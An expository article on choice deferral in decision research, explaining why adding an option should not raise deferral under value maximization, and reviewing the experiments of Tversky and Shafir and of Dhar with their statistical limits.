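# Choice deferral: when adding an attractive option makes people put off a decision

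## What choice deferral is and why an added option should not increase it

Choice deferral means considering the available options and, for now, choosing none of them. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers study it because people can put off most everyday decisions. The subject took its present form in 1992, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported in *Choice under Conflict* that adding options or improving them can make people more likely to defer. Under the standard theory of choice, this should not happen, and large replications published in 2023 have cast doubt on whether it does. Understanding both the finding and the doubt requires knowing why a second good option should not make anyone wait, and the reasoning depends on what the person does instead of choosing.

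Suppose a shopper who needs a new laptop finds one at a fair price, with a 13-inch display and a weight of 3 pounds, and is ready to buy it. Then the shopper notices another at the same price that has a 15-inch display but weighs 6 pounds, and is about as good overall. The shopper goes back and forth for fifteen minutes and leaves without buying either.

### Four ways of not choosing

That shopper may have done any of four things. They may have decided to wait, planning to choose between the two machines on Saturday. They may have sought more options, by asking the shop to order other models or by trying a different shop. They may have settled for the status quo, which is what continues if nobody chooses anything, and kept the old laptop for another year. Or they may have decided that neither machine was worth having and dropped the idea.

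Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, distinguishes keeping the status quo from rejecting every option, though the two look the same to a seller. The paper uses two examples from a textbook on choice analysis. A tenant whose lease is running out can compare the present flat with new ones on rent, size and location. A person deciding whether to see one of three films can't compare them with staying at home on ticket price or running time, because staying at home has neither. That person may still prefer to stay at home, for instance if all three films are romantic comedies and they dislike the genre.

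Waiting, searching and keeping the status quo all count as choice deferral, but outright rejection does not, because it ends the decision. Deferral and rejection are harder to separate in experiments, where the distinction depends on the wording of the no-choice option, the response that lets a participant select none of the options. In the first study in Dhar's (1997) *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, participants could decline to choose either by collecting more information or by looking for new alternatives. Each of these needs a separate argument for why an added option should not increase it.

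Gerasimou thinks that recording only a person's final choice, and ignoring how long they put it off, discards evidence. Gerasimou's examples include employees who had to pick a pension plan and had not signed up a day, a week or a month after the first notice, some of whom perhaps never did. Gerasimou also compares a doctor who prescribes a drug after several reminders with one who prescribes it at once. The two have behaved differently, and the difference is evidence about both the doctor and the drugs.

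### Value maximization and the trip to Rome

The standard theory rests on value maximization, the principle that each option has a fixed value for the person choosing and that the person takes the one with the highest value. Dhar notes that utility theory can treat not choosing as one more option with its own value, such as the value of keeping the old laptop. Whether the shopper buys then depends only on whether the better new machine is worth more to them than the old one, not on how hard it was to work out which new machine is better.

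An example usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage shows what this leaves out. Someone cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. They are then offered a third option, the same Rome trip with a small bonus, say twenty dollars. Choosing between the two Rome trips is easy. The one without the bonus is a dominated option, meaning that it is no better than the other in any respect and worse in at least one. Similarly, a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13-inch display is dominated by the 3-pound machine if the two match in everything else. But most people would find it as hard as before to choose between Paris and Rome, even with the bonus.

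The traveller's hesitation cannot come from Paris and Rome having exactly the same value, because adding twenty dollars to Rome should then have ended it. In a footnote, Dhar similarly distinguishes indifference, where people do not care which outcome they get and can pick at random, from indecision, where they are not yet ready to commit.

The traveller's trouble is usually called decision conflict, the difficulty of choosing when each option is better than the other in some respect. Dhar concedes that nobody has defined it precisely, but researchers generally assume that it grows as the options differ more in their advantages and disadvantages. A value maximizer may well feel this conflict too, but it doesn't affect whether that person books a trip.

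### Why the share deferring cannot rise

Call the light laptop *x*, the heavy one *y*, and leaving with neither *n*. Suppose a shopper ranks all three, and that the ranking stays the same whatever is on the shelf. This shopper leaves with neither machine only if *n* ranks above *x* and also above *y*. But in that case *n* ranks above *x*, so the shopper would have left empty-handed with *x* alone on the shelf. Everyone who defers when there are two laptops would also have deferred when there was one. Writing P(*n* | …) for the share of people who select neither from a given set:

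P(*n* | *x*, *y*) ≤ P(*n* | *x*)

Under the principle of regularity, an added option should not increase deferral, because adding an option cannot raise the share of people who choose any option already available, including the option to defer. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) traces the principle to work by Patrick Suppes and Duncan Luce in 1965.

Shoppers' preferences differ, since one may carry a laptop all day while another keeps it on a desk. These differences don't weaken the argument, because there are only six ways to rank three things without ties.

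| Ranking, best first | With *x* alone | With *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y*, *n* | buys *x* | buys *x* |
| *x*, *n*, *y* | buys *x* | buys *x* |
| *y*, *x*, *n* | buys *x* | buys *y* |
| *y*, *n*, *x* | defers | buys *y* |
| *n*, *x*, *y* | defers | defers |
| *n*, *y*, *x* | defers | defers |

Adding the second laptop changes what two groups of people do. Those who rank *y*, *x*, *n* switch from *x* to *y*, and those who rank *y*, *n*, *x* buy *y* instead of deferring. Nobody moves from buying to deferring, so deferral can't increase, however many people hold each ranking. This is still true when some people rank options equally, provided they break ties by something like a coin toss.

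The result also holds if one person's tastes shift from day to day. Economists represent this with random utility models, in which each option's value varies by chance and the person takes whichever is highest at that moment. Deferring from *x* and *y* then requires *n* to exceed both, which can't be more likely than *n* exceeding *x*. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, prove regularity for the whole family of models, including the version in which people put different weights on price and comfort. Their proof assumes that adding an option doesn't change the pattern of chance variation. If the new option changes how people value the others, or whether they notice them, regularity is no longer guaranteed.

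A customer with a fixed ranking has to choose in a fairly odd way to break the inequality. *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors* (2021) gives the example of a customer who always takes the second-ranked option among those available. This customer ranks product 3 first, then buying nothing, then product 1, then product 2. When only products 1 and 2 are in stock, buying nothing ranks first and product 1 second, so the customer buys product 1. Adding product 3 moves buying nothing into second place, so the customer buys nothing.

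### When not choosing means looking further

The argument so far assumes that the value of *n* doesn't depend on which options are on offer. This is true of keeping the old laptop, but not of searching further. A shopper who visits other shops can usually come back for a laptop already seen, so the value of searching depends on the options already found, and the table no longer settles the question.

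The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the rational policy for this situation in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He pictures a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside and a fee for opening it. The searcher opens them one at a time and, on stopping, keeps the best reward found. A fallback reward, available from the start, can stand for a current job or for doing without the product. The searcher should ask for another option only if the expected improvement over the best one so far exceeds the fee.

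Suppose the best laptop so far is worth 10 to the shopper, and another shop would offer one whose worth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. If the new laptop is worth less than 10, the shopper can refuse it and lose only the trouble of the trip. There is a 2 in 12 chance that it is worth more than 10, in which case the improvement averages 1. The expected gain is therefore 2/12, or about 0.17, and the trip is worth making if its trouble is less than that in the same units.

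Adding a second laptop, also worth 10, leaves the best available value at 10 and the expected gain from searching further at 0.17. The same is true if the second laptop is worth 7. If it is worth 11, the expected gain drops to 1/24, about 0.04, and the shopper has less reason to keep searching. So a new option either weakens the case for searching or leaves it unchanged. In Weitzman's model, the best reward so far is all that matters about what the searcher has already found.

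The same comparison can serve as a cutoff. Weitzman gives each closed box a reservation price, the reward in hand at which opening the box would exactly break even. In the notation of *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), which leaves out the discounting of later rewards, the reservation price σ solves

*c* = E[max(*v* − σ, 0)]

where *c* is the cost of opening the box, *v* the reward inside it, and E an average over everything the box might contain. With the laptops and a cost of 0.1, σ comes to about 10.45, so a shopper holding a 10 should look further. At a cost of 0.25 it is about 9.55 and the shopper should buy. The calculation considers one more box and then stopping, which looks short-sighted, but Weitzman proved that a searcher who opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best reward in hand exceeds every remaining one, cannot do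 better.

Weitzman acknowledged that many of the assumptions are unrealistic. The searcher can always return to an earlier find, is not averse to risk, faces no deadline and knows what each search will cost. Above all, the rewards are independent, so the searcher learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. If the heavy laptop makes the shopper think that the market is better or more varied than it had seemed, continuing to search can be sensible. This assumption is also crucial in a much more general setting. In *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets*, Pavan and Fershtman (2020) let a person alternate between examining known options and looking for new ones. They find that the decision to look for new ones depends on the make-up of the current set only through what it reveals about the chance of finding them.

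A second option can give a value maximizer a good reason to defer if waiting allows them to learn more about the available options. Suppose each new laptop is equally likely to be worth 9 or 11, and the shopper's old one is worth 6. With one new laptop on offer, reading reviews is pointless because the shopper will buy it either way. With two, the shopper can read about one, buy it if it is worth 11, and otherwise buy the other, which is worth 10 on average. This raises the expected value from 10 to 10.5, so adding the second laptop makes it rational to delay if the effort of reading reduces that value by less than 0.5.

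### Which results would break the principle

Showing a clean violation requires two randomly formed groups with the same no-choice option. One group sees *x*, and the other sees *x* and *y*. The participants must already know all they can learn about both options, and *y* must not give them any information about what else exists. If a larger share of the second group defers, by more than chance would explain, at least some of those people are not maximizing fixed values.

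Comparing two pairs of options can also test value maximization. A value maximizer offered *x* and an option dominated by *x* will defer as often as when offered *x* alone, because the dominated option is never the best available. Offering *x* with a rival *y* can only leave the deferral rate the same or lower it. If people deferred more when offered *x* and *y* than when offered *x* and the dominated option, that would therefore violate value maximization, even though neither pair contains the other.

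Many striking results would not violate regularity. People may take longer over two laptops than over one. Sales of *x* may fall sharply when *y* is added. Half the participants may turn down both laptops, but without a comparison group offered only one, this may only mean that the laptops were bad. Regularity also does not require deferral to fall by any particular amount. In the simplest random utility model, the multinomial logit, adding a *y* exactly as attractive as *x* and *n* cuts the share deferring from a half to a third. If *y* is just *x* in another colour, the share will probably stay close to a half. That contradicts the logit, which requires the ratio between the shares of *x* and *n* to stay the same whatever else is on offer, but it is compatible with regularity.

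Regularity has failed for the options on sale. Rieskamp and colleagues consider it a robust finding that adding a dominated option increases the share of people who choose the option that dominates it. For example, adding the 3.5-pound laptop makes the 3-pound one more popular. But this doesn't show that an added option can also increase the share who choose nothing, which needs separate evidence.

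Such evidence is harder to get than the inequality alone suggests, because an attractive second option also persuades some people to buy. Suppose 30 in 100 shoppers defer when they see only the light laptop. Adding the heavy one might persuade 10 of those 30 to buy, while 10 others who would have bought the light one defer because they can't decide between the two. An experiment comparing shoppers who saw one laptop with shoppers who saw both would then find no effect, since 30 in 100 would defer in each group.

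## The first experiments: gambles, apartments, CD players and pens

Tversky and Shafir reported all their studies in the four-page paper *Choice under Conflict*. They hypothesized that people are more likely to delay a choice, or look for other options, when decision conflict is high. Each study rules out some alternative explanations of its result but not all of them, and sometimes one study rules out an explanation that another leaves open.

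### Paying a dollar for another gamble

The search study asked whether conflict makes people look for more options. In one version, people chose between gambles that they then played for real money. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, describes the procedure. Participants first read through a list of twelve gambles, so they knew what was available. Each then saw two. Half of them saw this pair, which puts them in conflict because one gamble has the better odds and the other the bigger prize:

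- a 65% chance to win $15
- a 30% chance to win $35

The other half saw the same $15 gamble next to one it dominates, a 65% chance to win $14. Everyone could either take one of their two gambles right away or pay $1 to add a third and then choose among all three. The experimenters picked the third gamble at random from the list.

Another version used student apartments that differed in monthly rent and distance from campus. Continuing to search cost no money here, but participants risked losing apartments they had already found. On average, people asked for another option 64% of the time when choosing between the pair required a trade-off and 40% of the time when one option dominated the other.

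A value maximizer would not behave like this. The $15 gamble is in both pairs, so the best gamble in the conflict pair is at least as good as the best in the other pair. By Weitzman's reasoning, people who saw the conflict pair should therefore have paid the fee no more often than people who saw the other pair. Participants who paid gave up about a tenth of their expected winnings, since the three gambles pay $9.75, $10.50 and $9.10 on average.

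Letting people read the list first was a clever precaution because they already knew what they might draw, whereas a second good laptop may change what a shopper expects to find elsewhere. If the draw left out the two gambles on the table, the design even worked slightly against the hypothesis, since people with the dominated pair could still draw the $35 gamble and people with the conflict pair could not. The effort of reading a longer menu can't explain the result either, because both groups had two gambles in front of them.

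The study had no group that saw the $15 gamble alone, so the gap of 24 percentage points has two possible explanations. The $35 gamble may have made people hesitate, or the $14 gamble may have made the $15 one look like an obvious pick, so that people who would otherwise have searched took it. Either would contradict value maximization, but only the first would mean that adding an attractive option makes people defer.

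The apartment experiment shows that the idea applies beyond gambles, where some people may have struggled with the odds. But it is a weaker test of value maximization, because the risk of losing an apartment gives people a good reason to search more under conflict. Suppose that searching further carries a one-in-five chance of losing the better apartment and no chance of losing the other. Someone holding two apartments worth 10 each loses nothing, because the other is just as good. Someone holding one worth 10 and one worth 7 loses 0.6 on average, and so should be more reluctant to search, whether or not anyone feels conflict. The gambles avoid this problem because paying for a third gamble never took away the first two.

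The value of the options also mattered in these studies. Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, credit Tversky and Shafir with finding that people deferred less when both options were highly attractive than when both were less so, for the same difference in value between the two. The standard theory predicts this. The result is compatible with Tversky and Shafir's statement that improving a set of options can increase deferral, because they are talking about a different sort of improvement. Making both gambles better leaves the choice between them about as hard, whereas replacing the $14 gamble with the $35 one improves the set but turns an easy choice into a hard one.

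### One Sony and two kinds of Aiwa

The CD player study added the missing group. Participants imagined that they wanted a CD player, had not settled on a model, and were passing a shop with a one-day sale. A popular Sony player was on sale for $99, well below its list price. Some participants could buy only the Sony. Others could also buy a more sophisticated Aiwa for $169, also well below list price. A third group saw the Sony with an inferior Aiwa. Participants in every group could also wait and learn more before buying.

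*The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Effect on Decision Making* (Roller, 2011), a column for website designers, gives the figures for the Sony alone and for the Sony with the better Aiwa. When the Sony was offered with the inferior Aiwa, 24% chose to wait.

| On sale | Bought a player | Waited |
|---|---|---|
| Sony alone | 66% | 34% |
| Sony and better Aiwa | 54% | 46% |
| Sony and inferior Aiwa | 76% | 24% |

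When the better Aiwa appeared, the share of people who chose to wait rose from 34% to 46%. This conflicts with the standard theory, because regularity does not allow an added option to increase the share who choose nothing. Roller is most struck by the fall in the Sony's sales, from 66% to 27%, but 27 of those 39 points correspond to people buying the Aiwa, and plenty of people might simply like the Aiwa more. The other 12 points are the rise in waiting. That is a net figure, since some people who would have passed up the Sony may have bought the Aiwa.

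The Sony-only group might also help resolve the ambiguity in the search study. Waiting was 22 points more common with the better Aiwa than with the inferior one. Compared with offering the Sony alone, adding the better Aiwa raised waiting by 12 points, and adding the inferior one lowered it by 10. So a little over half of the gap looks like hesitation, and the rest looks like people finding it easier to buy the Sony when it sat beside something worse. Value maximizers would have ignored the inferior Aiwa, and waiting would have stayed at 34%. If the gambles worked similarly, a good part of the 24-point gap in the search study did not come from people being torn.

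Adding either Aiwa made the menu longer, but waiting went up with one and down with the other. These results don't fit the simpler theory that longer menus make people defer a choice.

Learning is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The no-choice option here was to wait and find out more, and a second serious candidate can make that worthwhile even for a value maximizer. A shopper might learn from a hi-fi magazine whether the Aiwa's extra features are worth another $70. The better Aiwa could also change what people believe about the market. If two brands are selling far below list price on the same day, prices may be falling generally, and people could get just as good a deal next week.

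The one-day sale counts against this explanation, since anyone who left to read reviews would miss the discount, which should have discouraged waiting. But the shop was imaginary, so nobody lost a real discount by choosing to wait.

The size of the effect is also a problem, because an experiment needs about 126 people in each group for the 95% confidence interval around a rise from 34% to 46% to exclude zero. The 22-point gap between the two Aiwa groups would need only about 35. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that people wait more with a rival than with a dominated option, but too small to show that adding the rival makes them wait more than they would with the Sony alone.

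### Pens or $1.50

The pen study addresses most of the questions that the CD player study left open. Eighty students agreed to fill in a short questionnaire for $1.50. Afterwards the experimenters let half of them swap the money for a metal Zebra pen. The other half could swap it for either the Zebra or a pair of plastic Pilot pens. Students could see the pens, and the experimenters told them each prize normally cost just over $2.

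When the Zebra was the only prize, 25% of the students kept the money. When they could also have the Pilots, 53% kept it.

The pens and money were real, so the objection that people lose nothing by missing an imaginary sale does not apply. Students also had little to gain from investigating further. They could look at the pens and knew roughly what they cost, and the alternative to a pen was $1.50, not a later choice between pens. That $1.50 was worth the same whether there was one prize or two. Of all the studies in the paper, this one comes closest to a clean test of regularity.

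People tend to keep what they already have. Shafir gives the example of car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which both let drivers pay lower premiums if they accepted a limited right to sue. In New Jersey the limited right was the default, and about 20% of drivers bought the full right. In Pennsylvania the full right was the default, and about 75% kept it. This tendency could explain why some students kept $1.50 rather than take a pen that cost more. It cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups, because all eighty students started with the money.

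The result may also have other explanations. An experimenter who offers a single pen may seem to be recommending it, or the student may feel awkward about refusing, and a second prize could weaken that pressure. The study also had no group that was offered the Zebra with a plainly worse pen, so it cannot separate the effect of an attractive alternative from the effect of any second item. The evidence for that distinction has to come from the CD player experiment.

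Then there is the matter of chance. Eighty people is not many, and it is worth working out how much they can establish. With 40 students in each group, 25% is 10 people and 53% is 21. The difference between the two shares is 27.5 points, and its standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 40 + 0.525 × 0.475 / 40) ≈ 0.105

or 10.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to about 48 points.

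The interval excludes zero, so the study is evidence that the second prize increased the share keeping the money, but it gives almost no useful estimate of the size of the increase. An increase of 7 points would matter little to most shopkeepers, while one of 48 points would mean that adding a second good product severely hurts sales. If just three of the 21 students had taken a pen instead of the money, the interval would have included zero.

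Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. Suppose that the second prize raises the share of people keeping the money from 25% to 35%. An experiment with 40 people in each group would detect that increase only about one time in six, because the observed difference would have to be around 20 points to be statistically significant. Any significant increase would therefore be roughly double the true effect, or more. Nothing here shows that this happened with the pens, but if it did, the original figure is a poor guide to the true one. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, which reports 40 replications with a total of 26,703 participants, casts doubt on whether these effects can be reproduced.

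### Why more time meant fewer questionnaires

Tversky and Shafir also offered students $5 to complete and return a long questionnaire. Sixty percent of those given five days returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline.

This is a strange result if people simply do what is best for them. Three weeks contain the same first five days, so anyone willing to fill in the questionnaire by Friday could have done so with the longer deadline too. Extra time should leave the return rate where it was or raise it, much as an added laptop should leave deferral where it was or lower it. Nor can the explanation be that some students didn't think $5 was worth the bother, since there is no reason for such students to have gathered in the group with no deadline. (The 25% does come with a small caveat. Without a deadline there is no moment at which a questionnaire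 is late, so some of the missing ones might have turned up eventually.)

In *Decision under Conflict*, the final report on a US Air Force grant, Tversky (1992) says that extra time can make people put off acting, just as extra options make them put off deciding.

This experiment shows that people delay, and that more room for delay can mean less gets done, but it doesn't show whether conflict is a cause. All three groups had the same task and the same reward, and nobody had to trade one attractive thing against another. The groups differed in how easily a student could leave the task until tomorrow. Ordinary procrastination or forgetting would produce the same pattern. A student with five days probably keeps the questionnaire on the desk, while one with no deadline puts it in a drawer.

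### Looking for a reason to choose

In Tversky and Shafir's explanation, people often treat a decision as a problem to solve. They compare the options and look for a good argument for taking one. If they find one, they choose that option. If they find a decent argument for each option but no reason to prefer one, they put off the choice, look for other options or stay with what they have.

This idea fits the CD player results well. A popular Sony at a big discount is easy to justify. When a better Aiwa is added, the shopper has a reason to buy each machine, the Sony because it is cheap and the Aiwa because it is good, and each reason counts against buying the other machine. When an inferior Aiwa is added instead, the shopper has another reason to buy the Sony, which is now clearly better than an available alternative. The idea therefore predicts that waiting should rise with the better Aiwa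 and fall with the inferior one, and value maximization allows neither change.

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, turned this into a general approach to decisions. They proposed that people seek and construct reasons to resolve conflict and to justify their choices to themselves and others. They used this idea to interpret deferral, decisions under uncertainty and the way one option changes the appeal of another. They also reviewed experiments that manipulated people's reasons directly.

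Some of the work on uncertainty resembles the deferral studies. Under the sure-thing principle in decision theory, someone who prefers an option both when they know an event has happened and when they know it hasn't should also prefer it when they don't know. Tversky describes violations in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or compete. Many people competed when they knew their opponent had competed and when they knew their opponent had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. Tversky's interpretation is that someone may have one good reason to act if the event occurs and a different one if it doesn't, but while the outcome is unknown, neither reason is clearly available, and the person may do something else.

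The standard theory assumes that shoppers arrive with a ranking of the options and that the experiment reveals it. Tversky and Shafir think that people often construct a preference while they are deciding, using whatever the choice makes salient. If people had no ranking beforehand, there is no reason to expect the shares to obey rules that follow from having one.

A defender of value maximization might reply that conflict should matter little. Shafir notes that if the options differ a lot in value, the decision is easy, and if they differ only a little, it hardly matters which one a person takes. Someone torn between two equally good pens could toss a coin to choose one. Conflict alone therefore doesn't explain why people keep the $1.50 instead. Shafir explicitly adds the assumption that departing from the status quo usually requires more justification than staying with it, so taking a pen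 requires more justification than keeping the money.

This explanation is plausible for the pens but fits the gambles less well. People who put off choosing between the gambles had to pay a dollar for a third, random one, and it isn't obvious why that should be easier to justify than taking one of the two already offered. The third gamble might have given them a reason to choose, for example by being clearly worse than one of the first two. Or they may have hoped to draw one so good that the choice would be obvious.

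The percentages don't show which of these explanations is right, because they record only what people did. People might wait because they lack a good reason to choose, because they find trade-offs unpleasant and want to avoid the feeling, or because they are unsure which option they like more, and all three would produce the same numbers. Redelmeier and Shafir later extended the idea to physicians, who routinely have to justify their decisions.

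The account is also vague about how much conflict a given pair of options creates. It makes a firm prediction when one option dominates the other, because then there is a decisive reason to choose the better one. In other cases it needs further assumptions. A 65% chance of $15 offers better odds than a 30% chance of $35 but a smaller prize. The same is true of a 65% chance of $2, yet very few people would pay a dollar to avoid choosing between that and the 30% chance of $35.

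## Dhar's experiments on options that are close in value

Dhar's rival explanation is that people defer when they don't know which option they prefer, which Dhar calls preference uncertainty. On this view, uncertainty arises when the attractiveness difference, the gap in the options' overall appeal to the person choosing, is small. When the difference is large, as between a 30% chance of $35 and a 65% chance of $2, the choice is easy. The number and size of the trade-offs should not matter in themselves. Dhar tested the idea in seven studies with about 1,340 students.

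### What each explanation predicts

Close options usually involve trade-offs too, so Dhar needed pairs of products that would separate the two causes. One product was an answering machine. Students saw a Panasonic for $39.95 that stored 30 minutes of incoming messages and one outgoing message. Some also saw an AT&T at the same price that differed only in storing 15 minutes of incoming messages and two outgoing ones. For others, the AT&T differed in four respects, because it also had electronic volume control and a message transfer system instead of the Panasonic's voice time stamp and digital messaging.

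If trade-offs cause deferral, the AT&T with four differences should cause more of it than the one with two. An AT&T almost identical to the Panasonic should cause hardly any, because the psychologist Leon Festinger had argued that conflict falls as options overlap more. If closeness in value is the cause, all these AT&T machines should raise deferral by about the same amount, provided they are equally attractive.

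The third explanation is rational search, in which an added machine can give a shopper more reason to keep looking only by changing what they believe about the market. A shopper who sees two good but very different machines has reason to think that other shops offer more variety, while one who sees a bad machine may conclude that other shops have little worth buying.

| Added option | If trade-offs cause deferral | If closeness causes deferral | If people search rationally |
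|---|---|---|---|
| Equally attractive, very similar | Little or no change | Rises | No rise |
| Equally attractive, very different | Rises | Rises by the same amount | Rises only if it suggests a varied market |
| Clearly inferior | No change | Falls | Falls only if it suggests a poor market |

Dhar takes the trade-off view to predict that adding an inferior option will not change deferral, because such an option adds no conflict. In Tversky and Shafir's broader explanation, being better than the machine next to it counts as a reason to buy the Panasonic. If adding an inferior option reduced deferral, that would therefore count against the narrow view that only trade-offs matter, but not against Tversky and Shafir's explanation.

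### One machine or two

In study 1, 190 marketing students imagined shopping for bookshelf speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. Each student saw either one attractive product or a pair. A separate group of 50 had rated the products beforehand, and found the attractive ones about equal and the inferior ones clearly worse. Students could buy, ask for more information, or look for other brands, knowing that the products they had seen might be gone if they looked elsewhere. The answers for the answering machine were:

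| On offer | Bought | Wanted more information | Looked for other brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panasonic alone | 58% | 7% | 35% |
| With an equally attractive AT&T, two differences | 42% | 7% | 51% |
| With an equally attractive AT&T, four differences | 45% | 5% | 49% |
| With an inferior machine | 77% | 2% | 19% |

With the two no-choice responses combined, 42% of participants deferred when they saw only the Panasonic. Deferral rose to 58% when they also saw the AT&T that differed in two respects, and to 54% with the one that differed in four. It fell to 21% with the inferior machine.

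The other products followed the same pattern. Across all four, adding an equally attractive second option raised deferral by 11 points on average, while adding an inferior one raised purchases by 14 points. Doubling the number of trade-offs made no significant difference, and the small difference in the averages was in the opposite direction to the one the trade-off view predicts. Dhar then tested four more products, including cameras that differed only slightly in shutter speed, focal length and weight. Adding a nearly identical option again raised deferral by 11 points.

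Among the no-choice responses, the share looking for other brands rose by 15 percentage points across the four products when students saw two attractive options, while the share wanting more information fell slightly. If people deferred because they couldn't tell which of the two options they preferred, we might expect more of them to want information about those options. They may have hoped to find a third option that would make the choice easier, but they may also have concluded that a market with two good sale offers probably had more.

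Study 2 dealt with that second possibility. Dhar gave 300 students a list of five products on sale across a chain of shops, then told them which one or two the first shop had. They could buy there or try another shop. All the students knew the same things about the market, and they gave similar estimates of the chance of finding another sale, whichever products they saw. Deferral still rose by 12 percentage points when the shop had two equally attractive products. Dhar reports that purchases rose by 19 points when the second product was inferior, although the percentages in the table show a rise of 17.

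The list made rational search an even less likely explanation for the rise. A student who found only the first good product in the shop could still find two others elsewhere, while a student who found two could find only one more and so had less reason to keep looking.

Study 2 also compared large and small differences between the options, and the deferral rates were almost identical, at about 47% each. These results don't rule out a moderate effect of trade-offs, because the margin of error on the comparison would be about 8 points either way even if every answer came from a different person.

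### Thinking aloud

In Study 3, Dhar tried to observe preference uncertainty directly. Thirty students talked through six choices. They deferred 44% of the time when the options were equally attractive and 22% of the time when one option was good and the other clearly worse. Two judges counted the favourable thoughts about each option.

Students who put off choosing between two attractive options expressed an average of 2.6 thoughts favouring the first and 2.4 favouring the second. Those who chose expressed an average of 2.6 favouring the option they took and 1.4 favouring the other. The deferrers also had more thoughts in total (5.2 versus 4.2), which is evidence against the idea that they simply avoided thinking about a hard choice.

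The averages of 2.6 and 2.4 don't show whether individual deferrers had balanced thoughts, because Dhar averaged the thoughts by the options' position. If one student had four thoughts for the first option and one for the second, and another had the reverse, each option would average 2.5 although neither student was balanced. Dhar's statistical test avoids this problem by using the absolute difference for each answer. Once the test accounted for that difference, the effect of which pair a student saw was only marginally significant. This is consistent with closeness causing deferral, but hesitating might also produce balanced thoughts.

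### The same options with a different task

Studies 4 to 7 test the explanation by changing what people do before or while they choose, and comparing groups that see the same pair of options. They are stronger evidence than studies 1 and 2 because adding a product changes several things at once, including the best value on offer, what people infer about the market and how good the first product looks next to the second. A Panasonic may seem better beside a poor machine, which would increase purchases without making anyone more certain of their preferences. None of these changes can explain a difference between groups that see the same pair. A person with fixed values would also have no reason to defer more after filling in a rating form.

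In study 4, Dhar asked students to rate how much each feature made them more or less likely to choose an option. One choice was between two holiday destinations. The first had good theatres, good restaurants and an attractive beach, but traffic jams and possible bad weather. The second had beautiful scenery, good museums and good party spots, but pollution and unfriendly locals. Dhar expected that rating the features would make the two destinations seem closer in value, because Wilson and Schooler had found in 1991 that students who evaluated every attribute of college courses gave the courses more similar overall ratings.

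Deferral of the holiday choice rose from 40% to 54%. Across this and three other problems (a blind date, a course and an apartment), deferral rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Students who rated every feature also saw the two options as closer in attractiveness, but no more similar, and this change in relative attractiveness statistically accounted for most of the increase in deferral.

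That change is surprisingly large for a short questionnaire. The reported statistics imply that the average difference in attractiveness between the options was about 2.2 standard deviations apart in the two groups. Students gave the attractiveness ratings along with their choices, so someone who had decided to defer might have rated the options as equal to match that decision.

Rating every feature could also have made both options look worse, since it drew attention to the pollution and the traffic jams. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) presents models in which people choose more often when the options become more attractive by the same amount, and also when the difference between them grows while their total attractiveness stays the same. If rating the features lowered the destinations' attractiveness from 7 and 5 to 5 and 4, the lower total and the smaller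 difference would both increase deferral. Dhar reports the change in the difference but not the change in overall attractiveness.

In Study 5, some students could buy both options instead of having to choose one. One problem involved two live albums on cassette at $5.99 each. When only one cassette was on offer, 18% of students chose to wait. When two were on offer but students could buy only one, 36% waited. When they could buy both, 26% waited and 34% bought both. Across four problems, deferral averaged about 27% with one option, 45% when students had to choose between two, and 23% when they could take both. Dhar estimates that letting students take both reduced deferral by 21 percentage points.

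People who had rejected both cassettes would have no use for permission to buy both, so the result suggests that many of those who waited found the cassettes acceptable. Dhar replies to the objection that "both" is a new option by arguing that this could explain the fall only if the two items were worth more together than separately. But it could also explain the fall if their values simply add up. Another problem in the study offered a film and a dinner on a Friday night, with staying in to work on a term paper as the no-choice option. If the film and the dinner are worth 2 each and the evening's work is worth 3, a person allowed only one outing should stay in, and a person allowed both should go out. Neither choice involves hesitation. However, these fixed values can't explain the 18-point rise when the second option first appeared.

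### Putting a price on a message

Study 6 returned to answering machines, along with cordless phones, binoculars and computers. Before choosing, half of the 190 students put a dollar value on individual features, for example by saying how much extra they would pay for one more outgoing message. Study 7 repeated the exercise with 160 students at another university, this time with one product clearly better than the other. For the answering machines, with the better one in study 7 as machine A, the results were:

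| Pair of machines | Task before choosing | Chose A | Chose B | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in attractiveness | None | 24% | 44% | 32% |
| Close in attractiveness | Pricing features | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| A clearly better | None | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| A clearly better | Pricing features | 76% | 12% | 12% |

Practice at pricing halved deferral when the machines were close in value, but barely changed it when one was clearly better. Across all the products, practice reduced deferral by 15 percentage points in study 6 and by 3 points in study 7, where the difference was not statistically significant.

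Pricing the features made people choose, whereas rating them in study 4 made people defer. Dhar's explanation is that money gives people a common unit. A student who would pay $8 for the extra 15 minutes of incoming messages and $5 for the extra outgoing message now knows that the Panasonic is worth $3 more. The difference is still small, but the student is surer of it. Whether people defer therefore depends mainly on how large the difference is compared with their doubt about it. The two trips to Rome were likewise easy to rank because the bonus, though small, was certain.

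Study 7 tested whether pricing simply helped people see that a machine was worth buying. If so, pricing should also have reduced deferral when one machine was clearly better. But without the exercise, only 18.5% of students deferred in study 7, compared with 44.5% in study 6, so deferral had less room to fall. The two studies also used different students, so the comparison between them is not randomized.

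### Whether closeness can replace trade-offs

Studies 5, 6 and 7 are stronger evidence against rational search than against the trade-off view, because someone who thinks that trade-offs cause deferral could have predicted their results. A shopper who can buy both cassettes no longer has to trade one against the other. Pricing features gives people practice at making trade-offs, so it should matter less when one product is better in every respect.

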